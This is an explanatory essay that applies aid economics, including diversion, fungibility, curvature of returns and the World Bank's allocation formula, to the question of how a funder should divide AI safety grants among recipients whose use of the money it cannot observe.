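# Allocating safety funding when recipients' use of it cannot be observed

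## What the funder decides, and what it cannot see

Foundations and governments fund AI safety research (work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm) partly through grants. The funder controls only the size of a grant. The recipient decides how to spend it and may have other uses for the money. An institute can spend part of a safety grant on a programme it prefers, and an AI company can report work as safety research when it mainly makes the company's systems more powerful. The funder has to divide its budget knowing that this may happen, but it cannot see which recipients divert money or how much.

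The funder has a budget X and N possible recipients. It gives recipient i a grant xᵢ, and the grants add up to the budget, so x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N = X. Each recipient then splits its grant in private. A share θᵢ, which economists call the pass-through rate, becomes additional spending on the intended purpose. The rest, (1 − θᵢ)xᵢ, is diversion, which in effect pays for something else. A recipient with a grant of $1 million and a θ of 0.7 adds $700,000 to the purpose. If recipient i already spent bᵢ of its own money on the purpose, its total effort is eᵢ = bᵢ + θᵢxᵢ. This effort produces an output gᵢ(eᵢ), such as papers or safety tests. The funder chooses the grants to maximize the sum of the outputs, but it neither chooses nor sees θᵢ.

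Most of the theory comes from foreign aid, where the recipient is a government and the purpose is usually to relieve poverty. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016), in *Foreign Aid and Governance*, survey this work and list four obstacles for a donor: recipients can shift money around or ignore the conditions, threats of sanctions lack credibility, donors compete with one another, and monitoring costs money. Economists of aid write about leakage, diversion, capture by elites and fungibility. A smaller literature covers grants to scientists, and Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, note that economists have given grants little attention. "Siphoning" is an ordinary word in these fields, with no fixed technical meaning. *Competitive Proliferation of Aid Projects* uses it to say that aid projects take up the time of the recipient's skilled officials. For a funder,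 siphoning means diversion that the recipient chooses and hides because it prefers the other use.

### Concave returns

Returns are concave when each further unit of spending achieves no more than the one before it, and usually less. The marginal return is what one more unit of spending would achieve. Suppose recipient A produces 10√e units of output from e million dollars, and recipient B produces 5√e. B is then half as productive as A at every level of spending.

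| Spending ($ million) | A: total output | A: gain from the last million | B: total output | B: gain from the last million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 1.2 |

Curvature, written R, is the percentage by which the marginal return falls when spending rises by one percent. For a power function g(e) = k·e^α, with α between 0 and 1, R equals 1 − α. The square roots in the table therefore have an R of 0.5. When α is close to 1, the marginal return hardly falls as spending rises.

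Navascués and Budroni (2018) argue in *Theoretical research without projects* that each extra unit of funding must add roughly no more research output than the one before. Suppose a group did poorly on a small budget and disproportionately well on a large one. With a middling budget, it could spend at the low rate for part of the grant period and at the high rate for the rest. Its output would then be an average of the two, which is more than the middling budget would otherwise yield. This works only if output is proportional to time, which they concede is only approximately true. A thousand postdocs given one day would not get far with a new line of research. The assumption therefore suits a whole institute better than a single scientist.

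Most of the measurements show diminishing returns to funding. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, an opinion article with data from the National Institutes of Health (the US government's funder of biomedical research), reports that a scientist's first standard grant yields about five publications and a third grant of the same size only about one more. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, find decreasing gains past a certain point in most of the available studies. They add that these studies did not assign money at random, which weakens any claim about cause, and that publication and citation counts are questionable measures. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016), which favours smaller grants to more researchers, also cautions that scientific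 output need not match benefit to society, a serious reservation for a safety funder, whose aim is to reduce harm.

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked 398 leaders of British life-science groups how many people worked for them and counted the papers each group published over five years. A group twice the size had only about one and a half times as many papers. But a straight line fitted the raw counts as well as a curve did, with about ten papers for a leader alone, about two more for each added member, and no sign that later members added less. The researchers thought output per head fell because the leader contributed most, and in larger groups that contribution was spread over more people. So a funder that adds staff to an existing group may face nearly constant returns, while one that has to pay for the leader first faces a fixed cost.

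Returns to funding are not concave where there are fixed costs or minimum team sizes. In the data that Wahls reports, the marginal return peaks at about $400,000 a year per scientist, and at half that amount it is only 25 to 40 percent of the peak. Wahls presumes that the smaller groups lack critical mass. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, trace the effect to interaction between colleagues. *Academic research groups* (2015) gives the formula: if each of N members contributes a, and each link between two members contributes b, the group's strength is aN + bN(N − 1)/2. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the group more than doubles its strength. But *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) describes a breakpoint beyond which quality rises more slowly with size, and a lower critical mass that a group needs to survive.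 Kenna and Berche conclude that support does more for medium-sized groups than for large ones, and that small groups must strive to reach critical mass.

*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* makes a similar claim about AI safety. It defends the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports such work, and puts the minimum viable scale of the fund's activities at well over $1 million a year, where $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years. Although this is an advocate's estimate, it suggests that a funder should ask about thresholds before it divides its budget into small amounts.

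### The best split under full control

Suppose that every dollar reaches its purpose and that the recipients have no money of their own, so that eᵢ = xᵢ. Take a small sum ε away from recipient j and give it to recipient i. Total output rises by about ε·gᵢ′(xᵢ) and falls by about ε·gⱼ′(xⱼ), where the prime marks the marginal return. If the two differ, the funder gains by moving money towards the higher one. It can stop only when everyone who gets a grant has the same marginal return, λ:

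gᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ if xᵢ > 0, and gᵢ′(0) ≤ λ if xᵢ = 0.

A recipient gets nothing if even its first dollar would achieve less than λ. Navascués and Budroni point out that with concave returns, a split that no small change can improve is also the best split overall, so this procedure cannot settle on a worse one.

Suppose the funder has $5 million to divide between A and B. It can use the table to allocate the money one million at a time. The first million goes to A, where it yields 10 units, and the second to B, where it yields 5. The other three go to A, where they yield 4.1, 3.2 and 2.7, since a second million would yield only 2.1 at B. A ends up with $4 million and B with $1 million. The marginal returns, 10/(2√4) at A and 5/(2√1) at B, are then both 2.5. Total output is 25 units, against 23.7 from an equal split and 22.4 from giving everything to A. B produces less than A from any given budget,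 but it still gets $1 million because its first million yields more than a fifth million would at A.

Navascués and Budroni applied the same calculation to six physicists and mathematicians who won an Austrian grant of up to €1.2 million each. They counted each winner's papers in the six years before the award and the six years after it, and fitted a power function to the two points. On these curves, an equal split of €7.2 million yields about 184 papers and the best split about 225. With €100 million the figures are 592 and 886, so an equal split loses more papers as the budget grows. I would not rely on these numbers, and neither do they, because they have only two points per person and consider the paper count a terrible measure. The winners also gained six years of experience between the counts, and this method treats any effect of that experience as an effect of the money.

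The exercise's more durable lesson is that the ranking of recipients depends on the budget. A researcher with a low α, who does well alone, can receive most of a small budget, while most of a large budget can go to a researcher with an α near 1, who can make use of a large group.

The rule of equalising marginal returns can fail when teams need a minimum amount of funding to produce anything. Suppose two identical teams each need at least $2 million, and the budget is $3 million. If each gets $1.5 million, their marginal returns are equal at zero, and neither team produces anything. Giving the full $3 million to one team would fund a working team. Where such minimums exist, the funder has to compare different lists of grantees and equalise marginal returns only within each list.

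All this assumes that the funder knows the functions gᵢ. Navascués and Budroni instead assume that neither the funding agency nor the scientists know them. With diversion, the funder also does not know the effort eᵢ that goes into the function. Diversion can shift the best split in either direction.

### Siphoning, fungibility and waste

Suppose an institute receives $1 million to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It might siphon off money by charging the grant for the salaries of engineers who are building a commercial product, and conceal this in its report. Or it might spend the whole million on testing, as agreed, but move $1 million of its own money from testing to the product. Its receipts would all be genuine, but it would spend no more on testing than it would have without the grant. This is possible because money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. Or it might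 spend the million on testing but pay far too much for computers because its purchasing rules are slow and clumsy. This is honest waste, from which nobody at the institute gains.

Siphoning and fungibility both lower the pass-through rate θ. Waste lowers g instead, because the money still goes to testing but achieves less there. Aid models often ignore this difference. Bourguignon and Platteau (2025), in *Aid allocation with optimal monitoring*, use a single leakage rate to cover local administrative costs, bad management and embezzlement. Combining them may do little harm when dividing a budget, at least if each kind of loss takes a fixed share of the grant. But the difference matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because the threat of punishment may deter embezzlement but will not teach recipients how to buy computers well.

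Inefficiency can also waste more money than corruption does. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) studied what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods. They distinguish active waste, which benefits the decision-maker, as a bribe does, from passive waste, such as inefficiency due to red tape. They attribute 83 percent of the estimated waste to the passive kind. The figure does not carry over to safety grants, because researchers can compare prices for standardised goods but not for safety research. Still, it gives funders a reason not to assume that every disappointing result is due to theft.

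### Four things a funder might observe

How much a funder can do about θ depends on which of four things it can see. It may see any combination of them.

| What the funder sees | At the testing institute | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Spending of the grant | Receipts and payroll | Earmarks (conditions on what the grant itself may buy) and paid monitoring |
| Total effort on the purpose | The whole testing budget, with and without the grant | Working out what the grant adds to the institute's own spending |
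| Output | Completed tests and their quality | Results-based funding, in which measured output sets the size of the grant |
| The recipient's preferences | How much the institute values testing against its other programmes | Predicting how much it will siphon from a grant of a given size |

Even a funder that can see how its grant is spent may not know whether the grant increased the recipient's total effort. Bourguignon and Platteau argue that a contract fixing the share of aid for the poor would fail, because the government could honour it within the aid project and cut what the poor receive through other channels. The funder would need to compare total effort with what the recipient would have spent without the grant, which no accounts record.

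A funder can avoid relying on the recipient's accounts by paying for results. In a model by Azam and Laffont that Bourguignon and Platteau describe, the donor observes how much the poor are able to consume, then pays more aid the more they consume. This is harder when results depend partly on chance and the donor cannot see the recipient's effort, as in a model by Svensson that Bourguignon and Platteau also review. A donor that wants to encourage effort must then give less after bad results, which is also when the poor need the money most.

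Preferences are the hardest to observe, and an example from Bourguignon and Gunning shows why a funder would want to know them. A ruling elite cares mainly about its own income and pays the poor just enough to avoid a revolt. Under one common assumption, that every extra dollar is worth the same to the elite, the payment to the poor stays fixed and the elite keeps all additional aid. A donor who sees money reaching the poor might well conclude that aid works, even though giving more would not help them.

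Formal models differ widely on how much the funder knows. In Bourguignon and Platteau's model, the donor has full information about how recipients behave, and only controlling that behaviour is costly. Most funders of safety work have less information than that. *Quantifying the Coherence of Development Policy Priorities* (2019) is closer to their position. It models a government that gives money to officials but cannot measure how much of it each one puts into the policy. The government gets only signals from society, which grow stronger as officials divert more money and sometimes allow it to catch an official doing so.

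## Splitting the budget when each recipient diverts a fixed share

The simplest assumption about diversion is that each recipient diverts a fixed share of its grant, so an institute that puts 40 percent of a small grant to other uses does the same with a large one. Suppose also that the funder knows θᵢ, the share that recipient i spends on the intended purpose. Of a grant xᵢ, the amount θᵢxᵢ then reaches that purpose, and the funder values what this money achieves at vᵢ(θᵢxᵢ). This value can be a count of outputs, like gᵢ under full control, or it can give extra weight to purposes that have very little funding. Assume for now that recipients have no money of their own and that diverted money does neither good nor harm, though the second assumption is doubtful when the recipient is an AI company.

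### The rule

The funder maximises v₁(θ₁x₁) + … + v_N(θ_Nx_N), with grants that add up to the budget X. As under full control, the best split equalises what one more dollar would achieve at every funded recipient. Only θᵢ of that dollar now reaches the purpose, where each dollar adds vᵢ′(θᵢxᵢ), so the condition becomes:

θᵢvᵢ′(θᵢxᵢ) = μ if xᵢ > 0, and θᵢvᵢ′(0) ≤ μ if xᵢ = 0.

Here μ is what the last dollar of the budget achieves.

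The pass-through rate θ appears twice in the condition. It multiplies the marginal return, because a leaky recipient delivers less of each dollar. It also sits inside the marginal return, because a leaky recipient has less money at work on the purpose and is further from saturation, so each dollar that does get through achieves more. To see which effect wins, hold the grant x fixed and ask how the value of one more dollar changes with θ:

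d/dθ [θv′(θx)] = v′(θx) + θx·v″(θx) = v′(θx)·(1 − R).

R is the curvature of v, −y·v″(y)/v′(y), at y = θx. If R is below 1, a higher θ makes the next dollar more valuable, so if two recipients are otherwise identical, the one that diverts a larger share gets the smaller grant. The two grants are equal if R is exactly 1, and the recipient that diverts more gets the larger grant if R is above 1.

Suppose two recipients hold equal grants and one passes on half as much as the other. Each dollar given to the one that diverts more delivers half as much, but each delivered dollar is worth 2^R times as much. With R = 0.5, the next dollar given to that recipient achieves 1.41/2, or 71 percent, of what it would at the other. With R = 1 it achieves the same, and with R = 2 twice as much.

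When the curvature R is the same at every level of spending, the best grants are proportional to θ^(1/R − 1). The money that reaches the purpose is proportional to θ^(1/R), which always rises with θ. So even when the recipient that diverts a larger share gets the larger grant, it spends less on the purpose than the other recipient does.

Diversion therefore differs from low productivity. A recipient whose output is worth half as much at every level of spending gets a smaller grant however quickly returns diminish. With square-root returns, halving one recipient's productivity cuts its grant to a quarter of the other recipient's, while halving its pass-through rate cuts it only to half.

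### An example with two institutes

A funder has $90 million to split between two institutes, a careful one with a θ of 0.8 and a leaky one with a θ of 0.4. These numbers are made up, and the arithmetic in this and later examples comes from the rule above, not from a published study.

Suppose first that v = √y, so R is 0.5 and the grants are proportional to θ. The careful institute gets $60 million and the leaky one gets $30 million. After diversion, $48 million and $12 million go to the intended work, and the total output is √48 + √12 ≈ 10.39.

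Now suppose each institute works on a separate danger and the harm remaining from each is 1/y, so doubling the spending halves the harm. Then v = −1/y and R = 2. The grants are proportional to 1/√θ, so the careful institute gets about $37 million and the leaky one about $53 million. About $30 million of the careful institute's grant and $21 million of the leaky one's reach the purpose.

| Grants, careful / leaky ($ million) | Output if v = √y | Harm remaining if v = −1/y |
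|---|---|---|
| 90 / 0 | 8.49 | unlimited |
| 60 / 30 | 10.39 | 0.104 |
| 45 / 45 | 10.24 | 0.083 |
| 37 / 53 | 10.05 | 0.081 |

An equal split does fairly well in both columns, losing 1.4 percent of the output in one case and leaving 3 percent more harm than necessary in the other. A funder that used the 60/30 split when the true curvature was 2 would leave 29 percent more harm than necessary. So a funder that cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on may reasonably ignore diversion if the recipients' pass-through rates are within about a factor of two of each other. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, equal shares would lose 11 percent of the output or leave 25 percent more harm.

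Evidence on curvature in research suggests that R is below 1, at least when output is measured in papers. Cook and colleagues' paper counts imply an R of about 0.4 when fitted with a power curve, and a lower R when fitted with a straight line, which fits equally well. But the harm that a safety funder prevents may not have the same curvature as a paper count.

### When the leaky recipient gets nothing

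Both of these value functions make the first dollar spent on a purpose infinitely valuable, so every recipient that passes on any money gets a grant. This is a side effect of choosing mathematically convenient functions, since the first dollar spent on most real purposes has limited value.

Take instead v = 1 − e^(−y/20), with y in millions. This could be the share of a system's flaws that an institute finds when each further dollar uncovers the same fraction of those that remain. Curvature is now y/20, so it starts at zero and passes 1 once $20 million reaches the purpose. The rule gives these splits between the careful and the leaky institute:

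| Budget ($ million) | Careful (θ = 0.8) | Leaky (θ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| 69 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 90 | 41.5 | 48.5 |

As the budget grows, the leaky institute goes from receiving no grant to receiving the larger one, though its conduct stays the same. When the budget is small, the careful institute still has plenty of flaws to find and makes better use of every dollar. Once a larger budget has let it find most of them, the funder does better to pay for the leaky institute's search, even though that institute diverts over half of the money.

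Aid economists have found the same pattern between countries. *Should Aid Be Allocated According to Need or Governance Capacity?*, a brief from the United Nations University's development economics institute (UNU-WIDER), summarises work by Bourguignon and Platteau on donors who weigh need against governance. A donor with little money and no influence over governance concentrates on the richer, better-governed country. As its budget grows, the poor there become less needy, and the donor starts to fund the poorer, worse-governed country too. The share of aid that reaches the poor may then fall, but the donor can still be right to spend it this way.

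All this depends on the institutes having separate purposes. If they look for the same flaws in the same system, so that only their combined effective spending matters, the funder should give everything to the careful institute. Whatever the size of the budget, 80 cents of each dollar given there goes to the common purpose, compared with 40 cents at the leaky one.

### Money the recipient already spends on the purpose

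With v = −1/y, the rule would give the leaky institute $81 million of the $90 million even if it diverted 99 percent of its grant, which is absurd. This happens because the formula treats the harm as unlimited if the institute's danger goes wholly unaddressed, making almost any amount seem worth spending. Few purposes would be wholly unaddressed without the grant.

Let recipient i already spend bᵢ of its own on the purpose and keep doing so when the grant arrives. (Recipients often do not, which is the problem of fungibility.) The condition for a funded recipient becomes θᵢvᵢ′(bᵢ + θᵢxᵢ) = μ. The effect of θ on the value of the next dollar is now

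v′(b + θx)·(1 − Rq), where q = θx/(b + θx).

The new term q is the share of the recipient's total effort that the grant pays for. The recipient that diverts a larger share gets more only if R times q exceeds 1, so R must be above 2 if the grant pays for half of the work, and above 10 if it pays for a tenth. The recipient's own spending weakens the saturation effect, because diversion then hardly changes how well funded the purpose is, but the loss on each dollar of the grant is as large as before.

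The next table gives both institutes the same amount of their own money and divides the $90 million again.

| Own spending of each institute ($ million) | Careful / leaky if v = √y | Careful / leaky if v = −1/y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 30 | 37 / 53 |
| 10 | 72.5 / 17.5 | 40 / 50 |
| 30 | 90 / 0 | 46 / 44 |
| 100 | 90 / 0 | 68 / 22 |
| 200 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |

Once each institute spends $24 million of its own, the one that diverts more gets nothing under square-root returns. Even with the much stronger curvature of −1/y, it loses its advantage at about $25 million. A new institute that depends on one funder's grants is therefore near the top of this table, where a high rate of diversion may not count against it. A safety team inside a large company, whose own budget is far larger than any grant, is near the bottom, so the funder should prefer whichever recipient diverts a smaller share.

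Own spending also lowers a recipient's grant directly. Suppose two institutes both have a θ of 0.8 and v = √y, but the first already spends $40 million on the purpose and the second spends nothing. The best split of $90 million gives $20 million to the first and $70 million to the second, which equalizes their total effort. This split is efficient if own spending never changes, but it is a poor way to encourage recipients to spend their own money.

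### Not knowing θ

A funder rarely knows θ and can at best assign probabilities to it. Suppose a recipient is equally likely to pass on 0.1 or 0.9 of its grant. With v = √y, the expected output from a grant x is (½√0.1 + ½√0.9)·√x, or 0.632√x. A recipient with a known θ of 0.4 would give the same output, since √0.4 = 0.632, so the funder should put 0.4 into the rule rather than the average of 0.5.

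This is because returns diminish. If θ turns out to be 0.1, the missing money would have paid for the most valuable work, whereas the extra money from a θ of 0.9 goes to work that is already fairly well funded. A low θ therefore loses more value than a high θ adds, and the difference grows with curvature. The next table divides $90 million between the uncertain recipient and one with a known θ of 0.5.

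| Curvature R | Known θ to which the even chance is equivalent | Grant to the uncertain recipient ($ million) | Grant to the recipient with a known 0.5 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 56 | 34 |

Uncertainty therefore always makes a recipient less valuable to fund, but it reduces the grant only when R is below 1. When R is above 1, the funder gives the uncertain recipient extra as a precaution, so that enough gets through even if the recipient diverts a large share.

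How much this matters again depends on the recipient's own money. If a recipient already spends $100 million on the purpose and gets a $20 million grant, the even chance under square-root returns is equivalent to a certain 0.49. The funder can use its best guess of the average for an established organisation, but it should lower that guess for a start-up with no other income, substantially if the possible values are far apart.

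These results hold whether or not the recipients' diversion rates are correlated, because the funder adds up the values. A funder that especially fears a year in which every grant fails would need a different objective, which would give it a reason to spread its money across recipients that are unlikely to fail from the same cause.

### How the standard aid rule treats weak governance

Aid donors have long had to choose between poor countries with weak governments and less poor countries with better ones. Collier and Dollar (1999), in *Aid Allocation and Poverty Reduction*, worked out the allocation that lifts the most people out of poverty. In their revised version (Collier and Dollar, 2002), the best allocation still depends on the level of poverty and the quality of policies.

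They begin with growth. Let P be the World Bank's rating of a country's policies, on a scale from 1 to 6, and A the aid it receives as a percentage of its GDP. From four-year averages for the years 1974 to 1997, Collier and Dollar estimate in the 1999 version that one more percent of GDP in aid raises the growth rate by 0.185P − 0.072A percentage points. For a country with average policies (3.3) and average aid (2 percent of GDP), that is 0.47 points. They then assume that growth reduces poverty at a known rate, and equalise the cost of lifting one more person out of poverty across all countries that get aid. The result is an explicit rule:

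A = 2.6P − (λ/0.07)·y/(αh).

Here y is income per head, h is the share of people who are poor, α measures how strongly poverty responds to income, and λ is the same for every country. One more point on the policy rating brings extra aid worth 2.6 percent of GDP. A country rated below a certain threshold gets nothing, because even the first dollar would achieve too little. The threshold is lower for poorer countries.

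Under this rule, better policy always brings more aid, whatever the curvature. One reason is that P in the growth equation adds to the effect of each dollar without making returns diminish sooner. If instead only θA reached its purpose, θ would multiply the gain from the first dollar and θ² would multiply the diminishing term, so a country with little leakage would gain more from the first dollar but also run into diminishing returns sooner. Collier and Dollar in effect treat a badly governed country as using aid unproductively, when it may be diverting it. The other reason is that their donor wants to reduce the total number of poor people and values each person's escape from poverty equally, however poor the rest of the country remains.

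In 1996 aid did not follow the rule. Across about a hundred countries, at a given level of poverty, aid rose as policies improved from bad to mediocre, then fell as they went from mediocre to good. Collier and Dollar say that aid tapers out with reform when it should taper in.

Their estimates also suggest that data on poverty is more useful to a donor than data on policy. A donor that knew only the countries' populations would give equal aid per head. Adding poverty data would increase the number of people lifted out of poverty by three times as much as then adding policy data. ODI's *Poverty efficient aid allocations*, a review by a British development think tank, also reports that poverty and income matter more than policy in these models. It adds that later research found many other influences on how well aid works, including economic vulnerability, external shocks, recovery from conflict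 and geography. A safety funder might conclude that it should put at least as much effort into learning which problems are neglected as into ranking its grantees by reliability, though the analogy is loose.

### Bourguignon and Platteau's paradox

Bourguignon and Platteau (2021) showed in *Should a Poverty-Averse Donor Always Reward Better Governance?* that Collier and Dollar's conclusion can fail. In their model, a donor has a fixed amount of aid and cares about both need and governance. If the donor is sufficiently averse to poverty, it cuts a country's share when that country's governance improves.

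In a summary of the article, Bourguignon and Platteau (2021) trace this to two effects. Better governance means more of each dollar reaches the poor, which makes the country a better place to send aid (the substitution effect). It also means the aid the country already gets leaves the poor better off, so they need further aid less (the income effect). The donor cuts the country's share when the income effect is larger.

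In Bourguignon and Platteau's later paper on monitoring, the donor values a poor person's income z at z^(1−ε)/(1−ε), where z is the person's own income plus the aid that gets through, and ε is the donor's aversion to poverty. Here ε corresponds to the curvature R, and the person's own income corresponds to b, so the paradox appears when ε times aid's share of the poor person's income is above 1.

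This condition is hard to meet. If aid raises the income of the poor by a tenth, it makes up one eleventh of what they then have, and ε has to exceed 11. Such a donor would value a dollar for one person about 2,000 times as highly as a dollar for someone with twice the income. Aid averaged about 2 percent of GDP in Collier and Dollar's data, so the paradox probably does not apply to most national aid budgets. It is more likely to apply where the funder pays for nearly everything the recipient does, as with many small research organisations.

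Bourguignon and Platteau show that the poor in the country that improves end up better off despite the cut, because the smaller grant passes through a better government. They also find that this result holds when the effectiveness of aid depends on its volume. Suppose the leaky institute in the earlier example raises its θ from 0.4 to 0.8, with v = −1/y and no money of its own. Its grant falls from $53 million to $45 million, but the amount that reaches its purpose rises from $21 million to $36 million. The careful institute's effective spending also rises, from $30 million to $36 million, because it receives the money cut from the other's grant. With v = √y, the improving institute gets a larger grant and its purpose benefits, but the careful institute's purpose loses because its grant falls from $60 million to $45 million.

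### The World Bank's formula

The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that finances the poorest countries, divides most of its money between countries by formula. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) gives the current version. After a basic amount that is the same for every country, each country's allocation is proportional to

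population × (income per head)^−0.125 × (performance rating)³.

The performance rating is a weighted average of ratings of public-sector management and institutions (68 percent), ratings of economic and social policies (24 percent), and the record of the Bank's projects in the country (8 percent).

The exponents determine the weight the formula gives to need and governance. Halving a country's income raises its allocation by 9 percent, while raising its performance rating by 10 percent raises the allocation by 33 percent. Excluding the basic amount, a country with ten times another's income gets as much per head if its rating is 10 percent higher.

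Suppose that the performance rating measured the pass-through rate and that recipients had no money of their own. The best grants would then be proportional to θ^(1/R − 1), so an exponent of 3 would be right if R were 0.25. That value is well below the threshold of 1 and fits Bourguignon and Platteau's view that the formula implies a weak aversion to poverty. The comparison is loose because a rating from 1 to 6 is not a share of money, and because a donor with a much higher R could also favour good governance if aid were a small part of what the poor live on. The very small exponent on income is harder to defend on those grounds.

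The Bank has been giving more weight to need relative to performance. It raised the exponent on performance from 2 to 5 when it changed the rating for its fifteenth funding round, then cut it to 4 in the seventeenth and 3 in the eighteenth. The first cut was meant to direct more money to the poorest countries, many of them fragile or in conflict. In the rough exercise, going from 5 to 3 raises the implied R from 0.17 to 0.25. Among other lenders, the African Development Fund uses an exponent of 4.125, the Asian Development Fund uses 2, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development uses 1, which would imply values of R between about 0.2 and 0.5.

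The Bank also makes exceptions. Since its eighteenth round it has set aside extra money for fragile countries. Some can receive up to 125 percent more than their normal allocation if they carry out an agreed plan. For certain countries in intense conflict with ratings below 2.5, the Bank calculates the allocation as if the rating were 2.5, which nearly doubles the formula's result for a country rated 2. Bourguignon and Platteau call such exceptions "sweeteners" and see them as a response to the risk that the formula would exclude the countries most in need. They would prefer a single rule that gives need its proper weight from the start.

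It is unclear whether any of these exponents is right. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group is studying how closely the money follows performance and need, but it will not test whether this split produces more development than another would. After more than thirty years of using formulas, the Bank still has no direct estimate of the quantity that the choice of exponent depends on.

### Why a funder might reward good governance anyway

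The allocation rule takes θ as given. If recipients respond to how grants are allocated, a funder that gives more to recipients that divert a larger share encourages diversion. According to the UNU-WIDER brief, it is more realistic to assume that donors have at least some influence on how recipients govern themselves. A funder might therefore promise larger grants to recipients that improve, even if the rule for fixed shares would give them less.

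The funder would have to make the promise in advance and keep it. Once the leaky institute has raised its θ to 0.8, a funder with v = −1/y does best by cutting the institute's grant, and an institute that expects this has less reason to improve. Bourguignon and Platteau also want donors to commit to a rule, but theirs would give more weight to poverty.

The reward may also fail to motivate the recipients that most need an incentive. With v = √y, the leaky institute's grant rises from $30 million to $45 million when it improves, but the amount it diverts falls from $18 million to $9 million. An institute that cares about its size or the grant's purpose benefits from improving, but one that mainly wants the diverted money would rather stay leaky. To change that, the funder would have to offer it more than the rule does or pay for monitoring.

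It is unclear from the evidence on aid how strong such incentives are. Collier and Dollar conclude that offers of finance have been ineffective in getting governments to reform. But they rely largely on a finding that more aid did not lead to better policy, which does not directly test whether promising more aid for better policy works. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, a 2009 evaluation found that countries with higher ratings and larger allocations per head had, on average, improved their development outcomes more. That could be because the incentive worked, because the money itself helped, or because well-governed countries do better anyway.

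Donors can also be too selective. Bourguignon and Gunning observe that donors have come to favour better-governed countries and neglect worse-governed ones, which are usually poorer, and regard this as one way in which money that could reduce poverty is misdirected.

The funder has a further reason not to give larger grants to recipients that divert more. It cannot observe θ, so it has to infer it from reports, audits and reputation, all of which the recipient can influence. If a low estimated θ brought a larger grant, recipients would gain by looking careless, and the funder's estimates would get worse. Reducing the grant instead rewards recipients for looking careful, which at least gives honest ones a reason to let the funder inspect their accounts.

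Such a policy often adds little harm. Suppose a funder with v = −1/y never gives a leaky recipient more than a careful one with the same returns. In the example with rates of 0.8 and 0.4, it would move from a 37/53 split to an equal one and leave 3 percent more harm. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, it would leave 25 percent more, and the funder would need good reason to think that recipients respond to the policy.

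## Splitting the budget when recipients choose how much to siphon

Assuming a fixed rate of diversion simplifies the analysis but ignores why recipients divert money. An institute with a $10 million deficit in another programme may take that sum from any grant it gets, whether the grant is $15 million or $50 million. A company may do as much safety testing as it thinks worthwhile and spend the rest of its grant on its product. In both cases, the share spent on safety depends on the size of the grant, so the funder influences the rate of diversion when it divides its budget.

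### Solving the game backwards

The funder moves first by setting the grants. Each recipient then chooses the split it prefers, spending yᵢ of its grant xᵢ on the purpose and siphoning off the rest. This is a Stackelberg game, which *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) defines as one where a leader commits to a move and a follower then responds.

The way to solve such a game is to start with the last move. For every grant the funder might offer, work out how the recipient would divide it. This gives a response function yᵢ(x), the amount that recipient i would spend on the purpose out of a grant of x. The funder then takes these responses into account and picks the grants that maximise v₁(y₁(x₁)) + … + v_N(y_N(x_N)). Where the responses are smooth, the last dollar must achieve the same at every funded recipient:

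vᵢ′(yᵢ(xᵢ)) · yᵢ′(xᵢ) = μ.

The new term yᵢ′ is the marginal pass-through rate, the share of the next dollar that reaches the purpose. Even a perfect audit of past spending would give only the average rate, yᵢ/xᵢ. If the share siphoned is fixed, the two rates are equal, so a single θ is enough. When recipients choose how much to siphon, one can have an average rate of 100 percent and a marginal rate of zero, or an average rate near zero and a marginal rate of 100 percent.

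A leader that knows the follower's preferences can simplify its problem by first deciding which action it wants and then working out the incentive that would produce it, as in *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (2024). A funder can likewise decide how much work it wants from a recipient and then calculate the grant needed to get it. But the funder's only incentive is the size of the grant, and for some recipients no grant is large enough to produce that much work.

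The three hypothetical kinds of recipient below show how much the response can vary. Their arithmetic follows from the condition above, not from any published study. None of them has money of its own to reallocate.

### Recipients that keep to a constant share

Suppose the recipient cares about both uses of the money and has logarithmic tastes, so that it maximises a·log y + (1 − a)·log(x − y), with a between 0 and 1. It shifts money until the last dollar is worth the same to it in both uses:

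a/y = (1 − a)/(x − y), which gives y = ax.

A recipient with an a of 0.6 spends 60 percent of any grant on the intended purpose. Its θ equals a, so the rule for fixed shares still applies. The funder only needs to know a, which it could learn by seeing how the recipient spent a single grant of any size.

The recipient siphons the same share of any grant whenever its own returns from the two uses have the same constant curvature, whether or not those returns are logarithmic. If its returns from one use diminish faster than its returns from the other, the share changes with the size of the grant.

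### Recipients that stop at a ceiling

Some recipients may value siphoned money at a constant rate, as a company might if each dollar spent on its product earned the same profit. Such a recipient gets 2β√y from the purpose, where β measures how much it cares about that work, so it maximises (x − y) + 2β√y. A further dollar spent on the purpose is worth β/√y to it, and a siphoned dollar is worth 1. It therefore spends the grant on the purpose up to β² and siphons off the rest.

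A funder has $30 million for two such recipients, one with a β of 3 and the other with a β of 5. With amounts in millions, their ceilings are $9 million and $25 million. The funder values each recipient's work at 2√y, where y is the amount spent on it, so if it ignored siphoning it would give them $15 million each. The recipient with the lower ceiling would spend 9 and siphon 6, the other would spend all 15, and the total value would be 2√9 + 2√15 = 13.75. With grants of 9 and 21, the total is 2√9 + 2√21 = 15.17, about 10 percent more.

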